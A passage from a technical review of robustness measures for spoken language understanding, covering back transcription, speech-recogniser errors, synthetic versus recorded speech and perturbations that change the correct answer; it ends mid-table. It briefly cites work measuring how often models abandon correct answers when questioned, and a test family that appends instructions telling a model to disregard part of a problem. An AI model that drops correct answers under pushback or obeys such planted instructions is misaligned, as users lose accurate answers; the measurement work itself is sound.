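Similar ratios appear in studies that question a language model's answer and record whether the answer changes. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports the share of all answers that changed, which is 1 − R123, and the share of initially correct answers that changed, which is 1 − R1. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) also separates the answers by whether they were initially right, because a change makes a right answer wrong but may correct a wrong one. It reports 1 − R1 and the share of initially wrong answers that became right, IC/(IC + ID + IS).

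Here are the measures from these other tasks, applied to the 1,150 altered FastSpeech texts:

| Measure | In the five cases | Equivalent score | FastSpeech intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative robustness accuracy | CC / (CC + CI) | R1 | 0.828 |
| Backward trust compatibility | CC / (CC + CI) | R1 | 0.828 |
| Initially correct answers that changed | CI / (CC + CI) | 1 − R1 | 0.172 |
| All answers that changed | (CI + IC + ID) / N | 1 − R123 | 0.198 |
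| Extended negative flip rate | (CI + ID) / N | 1 − R123+ | 0.184 |
| Negative flip rate | CI / N | none | 0.153 |
| Robust Drop, one version | (CI − IC) / (CC + CI) | none | 0.156 |
| Robust Relative, one version | (CI + IC) / N | none | 0.167 |
| Negative flip impact | CI / (CI + ID + IS) | none | 0.618 |
| Backward error compatibility | (ID + IS) / (CI + ID + IS) | none | 0.382 |
| Initially wrong answers that became right | IC / (IC + ID + IS) | none | 0.128 |

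Several of these values are close together even though the measures count different things, so a plausible number doesn't prove that a tester has used the right formula. Negative flip impact shows that 62% of the classifier's errors on the altered texts were on requests it had originally classified correctly, which none of the six scores shows.

The six scores also don't measure the initially wrong answers separately. *Are You Sure?* measures the share of them that changed, (IC + ID)/(IC + ID + IS). For the FastSpeech intents this is 52 out of 125, or 42%, compared with 17% of the initially right ones. A developer who plans to add rules that correct the classifier's usual mistakes would want to know this, because many of those mistakes will disappear or be replaced by different ones when the text is altered.

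## Experiments with speech recognition errors

Kubis and colleagues ran the first full test of the six scores in the 2023 study that introduced them. They used three language understanding models, two speech synthesisers and two recognisers. The FastSpeech intent counts analysed in the previous section come from one of these combinations. The other combinations show how much the scores depend on the kind of output and the recogniser.

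### Back transcription step by step

Back transcription starts from an ordinary written test set with expected outcomes. Each utterance goes through three steps:

1. A speech synthesiser reads the text aloud.
2. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, which gives h(s).
3. The language understanding system processes both the original text and the transcript, which gives b(s) and a(s).

The speech is synthesised and the expected outcomes come from the test set, so nobody has to record speech or label new data. The transcript can differ from the original text because the synthesiser mispronounced a word, the recogniser transcribed it incorrectly, or the recogniser wrote the same word in a different form, such as "10" for "ten". The texts alone don't show which of these happened.

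Kubis and colleagues used the English part of MASSIVE, with 11,515 utterances for training, 2,033 for development and 2,974 for testing. Starting from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, they trained three separate copies to predict the domain, the intent and the slots, respectively.

Of the two synthesisers, FastSpeech 2 converts the text to phonemes (the sounds of the language) and then generates the whole utterance at once, while Tacotron 2 works directly from the letters and generates the speech step by step. Both were trained on LJ Speech, a set of recordings of a single reader. The main recogniser was Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. Kubis and colleagues considered it a demanding choice for their method because it handles noise and unfamiliar material well.

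### Results for domains, intents and slots

The last two columns of this table, worked out from the published counts, show what share of all changed outcomes were changed errors (ID) and incorrect-to-correct changes (IC):

| Output | Synthesiser | R123 | R13+ | ID share | IC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | FastSpeech | 0.858 | 0.878 | 9% | 10% |
| Domain | Tacotron | 0.890 | 0.909 | 14% | 8% |
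| Intent | FastSpeech | 0.802 | 0.831 | 16% | 7% |
| Intent | Tacotron | 0.845 | 0.877 | 20% | 9% |
| Slots | FastSpeech | 0.339 | 0.420 | 30% | 3% |
| Slots | Tacotron | 0.366 | 0.454 | 30% | 3% |

Changed errors become more common as the output gets more detailed, probably because there are more ways to get a set of slots wrong than a domain. The accuracy difference doesn't count these errors, so it misses the most changes when the output is most detailed.

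The same calculation gives 1,212 altered texts for Tacotron, compared with 1,150 for FastSpeech. However, fewer intents changed from correct to incorrect with Tacotron (134) than with FastSpeech (176).

Two-thirds of the altered texts led to different slots, a larger effect than the standard measure suggests. Micro-averaged F1 for slots fell from 0.80 to 0.61 with either synthesiser, which is still a serious loss. Much of the gap arises because F1 includes the about 1,800 utterances that came back unaltered and gives partial credit for a command with one wrong slot, whereas R123 covers only altered utterances and gives no partial credit. Over the whole test set, the slots stayed the same for 74% of utterances with FastSpeech.

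Spelling differences probably explain some of the rest, because Kubis and colleagues do not describe converting slot values such as "10" and "ten" to a standard form before comparing them.

Working backwards from the published scores, as with the intents, gives 341 stable correct cases and 49 unchanged errors for slots with FastSpeech. The share of utterances with every slot right fell from 74% on the original texts to 32% on the altered ones. The slots were wrong both times in 276 cases, and in 227 of these the errors were different.

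### The same models behind a weaker recogniser

In an appendix, Kubis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. By the same calculation, it altered far more texts, 2,170 with FastSpeech and 2,072 with Tacotron. With FastSpeech, R123 was 0.783 for domains, 0.690 for intents and 0.304 for slots.

The language understanding models had not changed, so a robustness score for speech errors describes a model together with a recogniser. The scores also understate the difference between the recognisers. Correct-to-incorrect changes in intent roughly tripled, from 176 to 543. The number of altered texts grew by a factor of 1.9, and the share of them whose intent went from correct to incorrect grew by a factor of 1.6, from 15% to 25%. Only the growth in this share affects R123 or R1, because both scores exclude unaltered texts.

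### Can synthetic speech stand in for recordings?

If a synthesiser mispronounces a word and the recogniser faithfully transcribes what it hears, the result looks like a recognition error. To see how often this happened, Kubis and colleagues drew a random 10% of the altered texts for each synthesiser and asked an annotator to listen to the audio. The annotator saw the original text and the transcript in random order and chose the closer one, or both if they fitted equally well:

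| Synthesiser | Original closer | Transcript closer | Both | Acceptable readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech | 66 | 16 | 33 | 86% |
| Tacotron | 73 | 19 | 29 | 84% |

The check supports the overall quality of the synthetic speech but does not show how it affected the scores. In the check, 16 of 115 FastSpeech readings favoured the transcript. At that rate, the same would be true of about 160 of the 1,150 altered texts. If these were spread evenly, they would account for about 24 of the 176 harmful intent changes, but a badly misread sentence is probably more likely than average to lose its intent. A separate count for harmful changes would have shown how many were affected. Kubis and colleagues also mention only "the annotator" and give no agreement rate.

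The annotator heard only audio whose transcript differed from the original, so the check couldn't find sentences that the synthesiser misread but the recogniser transcribed as the original text. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News* (2026) reports such cases. In a pool of targeted examples, listeners confirmed 55 misreadings by one synthesiser, and a recogniser still returned the expected text for 46 of them. These counts don't give a general rate. A back transcription test would count such a sentence as unaltered even though the recogniser never received a correct reading of it.

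The second check compared synthetic speech with real recordings from SLURP, the collection on which MASSIVE is based. More than a hundred people made the recordings in ordinary home and office conditions. With Whisper, the scores on recordings and synthetic speech differed by 0.03 on average and by no more than 0.08. Kubis and colleagues concluded that synthetic speech was a justified substitute. Their appendix gives the same comparison for Wav2Vec 2.0, without discussing it, and there the two disagree much more. These are the R123 values:

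| Recogniser | Output | Recordings | FastSpeech | Tacotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Domain | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.888 |
| Whisper | Intent | 0.821 | 0.796 | 0.830 |
| Whisper | Slots | 0.431 | 0.363 | 0.388 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Domain | 0.654 | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Intent | 0.591 | 0.701 | 0.725 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Slots | 0.294 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

Across all six scores, the average difference with Wav2Vec 2.0 is 0.09 and the largest is 0.15. Synthetic speech made the domain and intent models look more robust than they were on recordings. This may be because LJ Speech comes from the same library of volunteer audiobooks as Wav2Vec 2.0's training audio, which would make the synthetic voices unusually easy for it to recognise. The conclusion that recordings are unnecessary holds for Whisper but not for Wav2Vec 2.0.

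Even with Whisper, similar R1 scores can accompany different numbers of failed requests. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the original text) was 16.3% on the recordings and between 11.2% and 11.7% on synthetic speech. More errors usually mean more altered texts, and at the same R1, more altered texts mean more failed requests. More requests therefore probably failed on the recordings, but Kubis and colleagues don't report the counts for recordings needed to calculate how many more.

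The SLURP recordings are also fairly easy. They contain no overwhelming noise, and the comparison used the same prompts for both kinds of audio, so it can't show what happens when people hesitate or correct themselves. *VoxMind* (2026) reports a small test of harder conditions, using a spoken assistant that operates software tools. People recorded 150 requests, 60 of them with deliberate stuttering, hesitation or background noise. The assistant's two tool-use scores were 86.0% and 60.7% on all 150 recordings, compared with 93.3% and 67.3% on synthetic versions of the same requests.

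*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) compares six recognisers' errors on 507 Turkish recordings and on synthetic copies of them. With one synthesiser's built-in voices, the synthetic set gave roughly as much information about a recogniser's real error rate as nine randomly chosen recordings. The correlation between a sentence's difficulty in the two versions was only 0.38, and in 24% of the sentence and recogniser combinations, the recogniser made an error only on the synthetic version. With another synthesiser, cloning the original speakers' voices raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Tuncer and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech is good enough for coarse comparisons of recognisers, but not for measuring absolute accuracy or locating failures.

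Their study measured word errors, not intents, so it doesn't directly contradict the Whisper results, but it does suggest that back transcription ranks systems more reliably than it assigns a case to any one sentence. Conclusions about components can also fail to carry over from synthetic to natural speech. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) separates the errors that a transcript corrector repairs from the correct text that it damages, much like the distinction between improvements and harmful changes. Letting a text-only model correct its own transcripts seemed very harmful on synthetic speech, with a loss of 2.78 percentage points, but the result on natural speech was compatible with no effect. Synthetic speech is still common, however. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, found that only 5 of 21 benchmarks of task completion by voice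 agents used real human speech.

### Ranking recognition errors by harm

To find out which recognition errors degrade language understanding, Kubis and colleagues first align the original text with the transcript. Their alignment algorithm finds the longest stretch the two have in common, then repeats the search on either side of it. Handwritten rules turn each remaining difference into an edit operation that would correct the transcript. For example, if the transcript has "at" where the original had "add", the operation is `at[replace_add]`. Other operations insert or delete words, add or remove letters at either end of a word, or split and join words.

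The five cases then determine whether each sentence is labeled 1 (harm) or 0 (no harm). The published ranking corresponds to R123, so every changed outcome gets a 1. A tester who prefers R123+ would label improvements 0 instead.

Finally, a logistic regression predicts the label from the edit operations. In its usual form, with p as the probability of harm, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

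Here x₁ is 1 if the sentence contains the first edit operation and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the other operations. The coefficient β₁ is how much that error raises the log-odds of harm when the other errors stay the same. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. Sorting the errors by coefficient puts those most strongly associated with harm at the top.

This ranking differs from a ranking by frequency. With FastSpeech, 14 of the 20 errors with the most harmful coefficients were not among the 20 most frequent errors, and with Tacotron, 16 were not. The most frequent FastSpeech error, "ollie" for "olly", isn't on the harmful list. The error "at" for "add" isn't either, perhaps because the rest of a request such as "add milk to my list" still makes the intent clear. The harmful lists include "max" for "macs" and, with Tacotron, a missing full stop at the end of the sentence.

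A developer should treat the order as a guide to which errors to investigate. The lists contain names and rare words such as "pondicherry" that may have occurred only once or twice, and Kubis and colleagues give neither counts nor margins of error for the coefficients. To decide what to fix first, a developer also needs to know how often each error occurs, because an error with a high coefficient may cause few failures in total. An error that causes harm in 90% of cases but occurs twice accounts for about two failures, while one that causes harm in 10% of cases and occurs 60 times accounts for six.

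Another limitation is that the regression gives each edit operation a single coefficient, regardless of context. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much recognition errors distort a situation, gives examples in which the recogniser drops the word "not". In one, the transcript wrongly shows Maya as available for lunch, although she will attend the meeting either way. In another, it shows her attending a meeting that she will miss. The regression would estimate one average effect for both errors. A tester can catch such differences by reading the sentences in which each highly ranked error occurs.

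### The 2023 challenge

In the same year, Kubis and colleagues used back transcription to prepare the data for their public competition on conversational AI. They took commands in English, Spanish and Polish from Leyzer, a collection covering 20 domains and 186 intents, and passed them through a speech synthesiser for each language and then through Whisper. They left most of the training utterances intact so that entrants couldn't simply learn a list of misheard words and their corrections. Nine teams made 28 submissions.

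The organisers ranked the entries by exact match accuracy alone and reported domain, intent and slot results as supplementary figures. They couldn't have used the six scores, because entrants received only one version of each test utterance and returned one output for it, which gives a(s) but not b(s).

The ranking therefore can't separate errors that the recogniser caused from errors that the system would have made anyway. Jadczak and Jaworski describe the winning system in *Boosting conversational AI correctness by accounting for ASR errors* and list some of its errors. The system generates the domain, intent and slots as a single piece of text. For "it is too cold in here", which shows no sign of a recognition error, it opened the weather forecast instead of adjusting the air conditioner. For "give me information about my events", it opened the calendar. Jadczak and Jaworski consider this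 acceptable, but the test set accepts only a different calendar intent.

The winner's accuracy also differed greatly between languages, which the overall ranking did not show. Its exact match accuracy was 0.884 in Spanish and 0.799 in Polish but only 0.569 in English, where the organisers' baseline reached 0.686. The winner had particular trouble with English numbers written as words. On inputs containing "hundred", its intent accuracy was 42 points below the baseline's. Outputs for the undamaged sentences would have shown whether recognition errors contributed to this.

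### Systems that take audio directly

The 2023 experiments assume that a recogniser passes text to a separate language understanding system. Speech language models, which have become common since then, take audio directly and return text or a structured command. They produce no transcript along the way that a tester could use as h(s), so the tester has to define "before" and "after" in another way. Each choice answers a different question:

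| Before | After | What a change reflects |
|---|---|---|
| correct transcript | audio | everything lost by speaking instead of typing |
| clean audio | the same audio with noise | noise alone |
| correct transcript, given to the original text model | audio, given to the speech model built from it | speech input and the retraining for speech |
| audio, given to a pipeline | the same audio, given to a speech model | replacing one system with the other |

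As with model updates, there are no altered texts by which to select samples, so the denominator includes every sample. For a fair comparison, the pipeline's denominator must also include every sample.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, ran a comparison that fits the first two definitions. Their speech models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, and their pipelines combined Whisper with text models of the same sizes from the same family. They trained both kinds of system only on written examples of each task. They then tested them on correct transcripts, clean audio and audio with a babble of other voices at five levels. At the loudest level, 0 dB, the babble is as loud as the speaker. These are the results for the larger models, in percent:

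| Task | System | Transcript | Clean audio | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands, whole command | speech model | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.8 | 65.8 |
| | pipeline | 100.0 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 60.2 |
| SLURP, intent | speech model | 91.6 | 86.0 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| | pipeline | 91.2 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 26.1 |
| SLURP, slots (F1) | speech model | 83.2 | 65.1 | 42.3 | 22.4 |
| | pipeline | 83.9 | 59.8 | 39.6 | 20.7 |
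| In-house smart-home commands | speech model | 94.4 | 90.2 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
| | pipeline | 93.9 | 89.7 | 73.6 | 44.8 |

The speech model did better on audio throughout. With the smaller models, the advantage was less consistent. On SLURP slots, for example, the pipeline was slightly ahead at 5 dB and ahead at every louder level. The two kinds of system also fail differently. Whisper transcribed "heat down" as "feet down", and the pipeline produced a command to switch off something called "feet", while the speech model correctly produced one to lower the heat. But when a user asked for rap music, the speech model returned "rock", although Whisper had transcribed the request correctly.

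Choi and colleagues report accuracies and F-scores, but not how often each of the five cases occurred. The six scores can still be calculated for Fluent Speech Commands, a set of smart-home requests, because both systems got every transcript right. With no errors to repair, repeat or change, only CC and CI occur, and all six scores equal the accuracy on audio. At 0 dB, this accuracy is 0.658 for the speech model and 0.602 for the pipeline.

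On SLURP, the accuracies give only a range for R1. At 5 dB the speech model got 59.5% of intents right. At most 8.4% of the samples can have gone from wrong to right, because the model got only that many wrong from the transcript. Its R1 must therefore be between 0.557 and 0.649, and the pipeline's between 0.459 and 0.556. The ranges don't overlap, so the speech model also has the higher R1, though perhaps only slightly.

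In contrast, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found that noise hurt speech models more than the strongest pipeline. It compared four speech models with pipelines, three of which contained the same language model as one of the speech models. With babble noise at 0 dB, the strongest pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on tasks that depend only on the words, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of those tasks, sentiment and common-sense questions. On sentiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of that pipeline with clean audio and 5.6 points behind at 0 dB.

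The studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Billa used synthetic voices for these tasks, tested different speech models and didn't train them for each task. Choi and colleagues trained theirs for each task and used recorded commands, but they tested only one model family, with one training run each. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) found a similar advantage for a speech model in Korean question answering, but they used the same Qwen model and call the result preliminary. The evidence so far supports an advantage only for particular speech models and tasks.

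Billa's comparison also fits the last definition in the table of "before" and "after", with the pipeline's answer as b and the speech model's as a. When Ultravox, one of the speech models, and its matching pipeline both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. This is IS/(IS + ID), the share of persistent errors that stay the same. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the errors came from the language model that both systems use. Equal accuracies couldn't have shown that replacing one system with the other would leave most of their shared mistakes unchanged.

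### Use of the scores since 2023

Searches of recent preprints found no use of the six scores in 2025 or 2026. Researchers cite the 2023 study but report other measures. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) cites it and examines how task performance declines as transcripts get noisier. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam, 2026) measures how well six classifiers recognise what a speaker is doing, such as asking a question or signalling attention, and reports differences in macro-averaged F1.

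Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam had much of the data needed to compute the scores. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong (CI) with the number that went from wrong to right (IC). But in their main experiments they retrained each classifier on the altered text, so b and a came from different models, and a change in the outcome could reflect either the new text or the new training. In a separate test on recorded meetings, they kept the classifiers fixed and replaced the correct transcripts with Whisper's, which had a word error rate of 41%. Macro-averaged F1 fell by 0.14 to 0.28. The design of this test suits the six scores, and computing them would require only the outputs the classifiers had already produced.

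## Perturbations that change the right answer

All five cases rest on the assumption that the expected outcome for the original input is still right for the perturbed one. Kubis and colleagues judge both b(s) and a(s) by the same e(s). This is harmless for a typo such as "nien", since a reader can see what the writer meant. It is a problem when the recogniser turns the alarm request into a different but valid one, for example by writing "five" for "nine". A system that returns nine am for the original text and five am for the transcript has interpreted both correctly, but the pair counts as a correct-to-incorrect change. The pair would count as stable correct only if the system returned nine am for the transcript too, even though the transcript says "five".

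### What the user wanted and what the text means

Comparing a with e shows whether the recogniser and the language understanding system together gave the user the right alarm. To check whether the language understanding system correctly interpreted the text it received, a tester needs a second expected outcome, e′(s), the right outcome for the perturbed text taken by itself. In the example, e is nine am and e′ is five am.

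This limits the advice of Kubis and colleagues to use R13+ for testing the language understanding system on its own. With e as the only reference, R13+ also counts the recogniser's changes as that system's errors, so it doesn't measure how often the system misreads its input. Their advice on R1 doesn't have this problem, because it applies to the recogniser and the language understanding system together.

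This affects slots more than intents. A misheard hour doesn't change the intent, but a slot model that selects words from its input can't return "nine" if the input doesn't contain it. Some of the 507 harmful slot changes with FastSpeech were therefore probably unavoidable for any model of that kind. The published counts don't separate these from errors the model could have avoided.

### How often the meaning changes

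In Korean, one wrong character can change the right answer to a question. Many Korean words of Chinese origin consist of one-syllable units, each written as a single character, and units that sound alike can have unrelated meanings. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* gives the example of a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar that became one about the calendar of the "first dynasty".

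Jung and Choi converted 1,500 questions to synthetic speech, added noise at seven levels and transcribed the result with Whisper. They gave the transcripts to four language models, together with the passage that contained the answer. In 1,206 cases the transcript differed from the question by exactly one character. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the exact expected answer in 53% of these cases, compared with 73% for all the original questions. The two figures cover different sets of questions, and Whisper may make the most errors on questions with rare words, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of the errors. It also doesn't show how many of the errors changed a question's meaning.

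Two further results suggest that most of the loss came from the recogniser. With the loudest noise, the four models kept between 63% and 71% of their F1 on the original questions, although some had started with much higher scores than others. If misreading had been the main cause, the stronger models should have lost less. Jung and Choi also added a note saying that the question might contain recognition errors and that the model should infer the original intent, which in effect means aiming for e instead of e′. The note changed the scores of the two largest models by no more than 0.006 and lowered those of the other two by up to 0.037.

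Deliberately tidying a transcript can remove the evidence for a label. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam deleted fillers from conversations before using classifiers to label what each speaker was doing. Their list of fillers included "mhm" and "uh-huh", which often make up an entire backchannel, a short signal that the listener is paying attention. In a set of call-centre dialogues, the deletion left 38 of 50 backchannel utterances empty. The label "backchannel" still correctly describes what the speaker did, but no reader could infer it from an empty string.

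Deleting only "um", "uh" and "erm" emptied no backchannels in the call-centre data, and the loss in macro-averaged F1 almost disappeared for the four neural models with a normal starting score. In a collection of meetings, the same deletions emptied almost no backchannels but still lowered F1 by 0.015 to 0.039, because the fillers there were useful evidence. An F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier lost a useful clue or the whole text.

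In an older user study, Moradi and Samwald showed 20 people perturbed sentences beside the originals. For changes that should preserve the meaning, such as typos, repeated words and altered verb tenses, participants judged that 94% of the sentences were understandable and meant the same as the originals. For changes that could alter the meaning (deleting words, substituting synonyms, adding or removing a negation, and reordering words), they judged that 39% of the sentences still fitted the original label, 12% needed a new one and 49% no longer made sense.

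Even the safer group's 6% failure rate can matter. If a tester perturbs 1,000 sentences and finds 100 harmful changes, up to 60 could involve sentences for which the original answer is no longer right. The riskier group is a bigger problem. Moradi and Samwald had annotators check the sentences with deletions, synonyms and negations before testing their models, but used the reordered sentences unchecked. RoBERTa's loss of 16.5 points on reordered film reviews may therefore come partly from sentences that no longer had a clear sentiment.

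Synonym substitution can change the right answer because programs often choose replacements by how close two words are in a model's numerical representation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked* that such representations reflect the contexts in which words occur. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so they can be close, and replacing one with the other reverses the sentiment of a review.

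### Correct outputs after the information has gone

The opposite failure is harder to notice because it raises the scores. Suppose a perturbation changes "wake me at nine am" to "wake me at am", and the system still returns `nine am`. The pair counts as stable correct, but the system must have guessed the hour, perhaps because nine was the most common one in its training data.

Something similar seems to have happened with the empty backchannels. A simple word-counting classifier, retrained on the tidied text, found 12 of the test set's 16 backchannels, as many as before, so a tester who looked only at those 16 would have seen no loss. But it now labeled about 130 utterances as backchannels instead of 34, which lowered its precision from 0.353 to 0.092. It had probably learned to label empty utterances as backchannels.

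Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied this effect in a task where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They removed every noun from both sentences. Earlier work had found that people struggle to label many such items, or can't label them at all. To measure what remained, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each system kept:

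share kept = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Chance accuracy is 1/3 because there are three labels. On MNLI, a widely used benchmark, the eight systems that answered directly had accuracies between 36% and 72% after perturbation. RoBERTa was at the top of that range, falling only from 87.8% to between 72% and 73%. On ANLI, where annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, with 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

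The likely explanation is that MNLI's hypotheses contain clues to their own labels. People who had to write a contradiction often used words such as "not" or "never", so a system can do fairly well without the premise. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 54.3%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on new items, based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later, which no model could have memorised. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its clues:

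| Words removed | Share kept, MNLI style | Share kept, without clues |
|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The advantage of the MNLI style reversed when the perturbation removed words such as "not", as expected if those words caused the stability. The exact percentages are uncertain because most of the new items had only one human annotator and the two styles also differed in length, but the direction was the same for every model tested.

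A model can keep giving the right answer after a perturbation for reasons other than a clue in the wording. On a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages containing the evidence. A simple classifier given only the questions did not beat the majority answer, so the models had probably learned the facts beforehand. The removed words may also be redundant, as in "Wake me at nine am", which is still plainly a request for an alarm without "am". A tester can distinguish harmless redundancy from guessing by showing people only the perturbed text and checking whether they reach the expected outcome.

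A system can also look robust because it never used the information that the perturbation disturbs. When Vasu and Mangannavar tested a query interface on questions with grammatical errors, a baseline of handwritten patterns kept 104% of its original score, while the trained model kept 76%. They call the baseline's result "merely deafness to syntax" and consider the comparison uninformative.

The 104% probably doesn't mean that errors helped. The published scores are consistent with dividing every result by one fixed baseline, although only 140 of the 500 questions received grammatical errors, and those 140 may have been easier than average. The remark about deafness is fair but incomplete, and it favours the paper's proposed system. If an error doesn't change the meaning, users want the system to ignore it. Ignoring syntax is a weakness only where syntax matters, as in a pair of questions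 about bedrooms "with a bed but no lamp" and "with a lamp but no bed". A system that gives both questions the same answer has failed, even if it handles bad grammar well.

### Filtering out changed meanings

The simplest remedy is to discard perturbed inputs whose meaning has changed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) automated this for variants of 100 school mathematics problems. A language model wrote 5,673 candidates. A program checked that the numbers needed for the answer were still there, and for most kinds of variant a language model also checked that the new text entailed the original. For all the answer-preserving kinds except layout changes, a model also judged whether the meaning was intact or the added text irrelevant. These checks, and a separate one for unanswerable questions, rejected 1,200 candidates,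 or 21%.

Entailment in one direction is a weak filter for commands. "Wake me at nine am on Friday" entails "wake me at nine am", so it would pass even though the old expected outcome has no date. Requiring entailment in both directions would reject it, but would also reject "it's my sister's birthday so wake me at nine am", which is a fair test. Golsefid's additional judge addresses this problem but introduces its own errors. The study didn't compare the judge's decisions with people's, which Golsefid lists as a limitation.

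For some perturbations, the tester has to decide whose instructions count before deciding which answer is right, and no meaning check can settle that. One of Golsefid's perturbation families appends instructions that conflict with the problem, such as a command to disregard part of it, and keeps the original answer as the expected one. This makes sense if the added text comes from someone with no authority over the system, but less sense if the user wrote it, because people correct themselves, as in "wake me at nine am, no, ignore that, make it ten".

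Human checking is more reliable but slow. Moradi and Samwald's annotators needed about a minute per sentence. At that rate, one person would need about 19 hours to check all 1,150 altered FastSpeech texts, or about three hours to check only the 176 that led to a harmful intent change. The smaller check would find cases where the system was marked wrong for correctly reading the altered text. It would not find stable correct cases where the system missed a change in the right answer, so the tester should also check a random sample of the stable correct cases.

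Filtering also removes failures that users would experience. Removing every transcript in which "nine" became "five" gives a cleaner test of reading, but a tester who wants to know how well the whole pipeline works should keep those transcripts. In either case, the filter should run before anyone sees the outputs, because people are tempted to find fault with a sentence once the system has failed on it.

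### A second expected outcome

A tester can give a changed sentence its own expected outcome instead of discarding it. Moradi and Samwald did this for deletions, negations and synonyms. They corrected the label where a new one applied and excluded the sentence where none did, until they had 200 sentences for each dataset. In a speech test, the annotator should see only the transcript, because someone who has read "nine" may find it hard to judge "five" independently.

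With both e and e′, the tester can trace each failed request to its source:

| Transcript | e | e′ | After (a) | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wake me at five am | nine am | five am | five am | recogniser |
| wake me at nine a m | nine am | nine am | no time | language understanding |
| wake me at five am | nine am | five am | six am | both |

All three are the same harmful change when e is the only reference. The distinction tells a developer which component to repair.

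A second expected outcome also resolves the difficulty with clarifying questions. For "make me at nine am", the tester can set e′ to a question about what the user wants, while e remains an alarm at nine. This requires more labelling, and labellers will disagree more because the tester is also asking them whether a garbled sentence is clear enough to act on.

### Tests where the output should change

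A tester can also change the right answer on purpose. Negation is a common choice because its effect depends on the task. Adding "not" to a film review usually reverses its sentiment, but "What planet is not known as the red planet?" is still a question about a planet. After Moradi and Samwald corrected the labels, negation lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on sentiment from 94.0% to 83.9%, but lowered its score on question types only from 93.1 to 90.3.

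La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition of robustness allows for perturbations that change the right answer. A system is robust to a linguistic rule, such as negation, if its performance on sentences the rule produces is at most a small amount τ below its original performance. The output may change or stay the same, as long as it is right. They tested four kinds of small neural network that had about 90% accuracy on ordinary reviews. On simple negated sentences, the networks scored between 40% and 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. This suggests that they often classified sentences by words such as "bad" without accounting for the "not".

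Training the networks to withstand small changes in their word representations didn't reliably help. One kind of network scored 40% without this training and 39% or 42% with it, depending on the strength. Such training rewards a system for keeping its output the same, so there is little reason to expect it to teach the system when its output should change.

The expected outcomes in these tests need checking too. One of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's templates produces sentences such as "This thriller movie is not extremely bad", which they label positive. Many readers would read that as faint praise at best, so some of the networks' errors may be defensible.

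Perturbations in Golsefid's Knowledge Boundary family make a question unanswerable, so the system should refuse or point out the problem. For example, the answer to "A baker fills 6 boxes with 4 rolls each. How many rolls is that?" is 24. If the perturbation deletes "with 4 rolls each", the system should point out that the number of rolls per box is missing.

The original case table no longer fits. When e and e′ differ, an output can't be right both times and also stay the same, but every other combination of answers is possible. This gives seven cases instead of five:

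| Right before (24) | Right after (flags the gap) | Same output | Before | After | Case if 24 is the only expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 24 | flags the gap | CI |
| yes | no | yes | 24 | 24 | CC |
| yes | no | no | 24 | 6 | CI |
| no | yes | yes | flags a gap | flags the gap | IS |
| no | yes | no | 10 | flags the gap | ID |
| no | no | yes | 10 | 10 | IS |
| no | no | no | 10 | 6 | ID |

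The ideal behaviour, in the top row, would count as a harmful change under the old table. The row below it would count as stable correct, although a system that answers 24 without the second number has either guessed or memorised the problem. The last row would count as an improvement if the output after the perturbation happened to be 24.

Three of the six scores still work when the perturbation changes the right answer. R1 judges each output against its own expected outcome, as it does for the altered queries in *Dr.Spider*, and R13 and R13+ work if the tester does the same. R12, R123 and R123+ also reward a system for repeating its errors, which is no longer a sign of stability when the right answer has changed. It is best to report samples whose right answer changed separately from those whose right answer stayed the same.

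Golsefid tested four models on 389 unanswerable questions of five types. A language model rated each response between 0, for a confident answer, and 1, for clearly rejecting or flagging the question:

| What makes the question unanswerable | Average rating across the four models |
|---|---|
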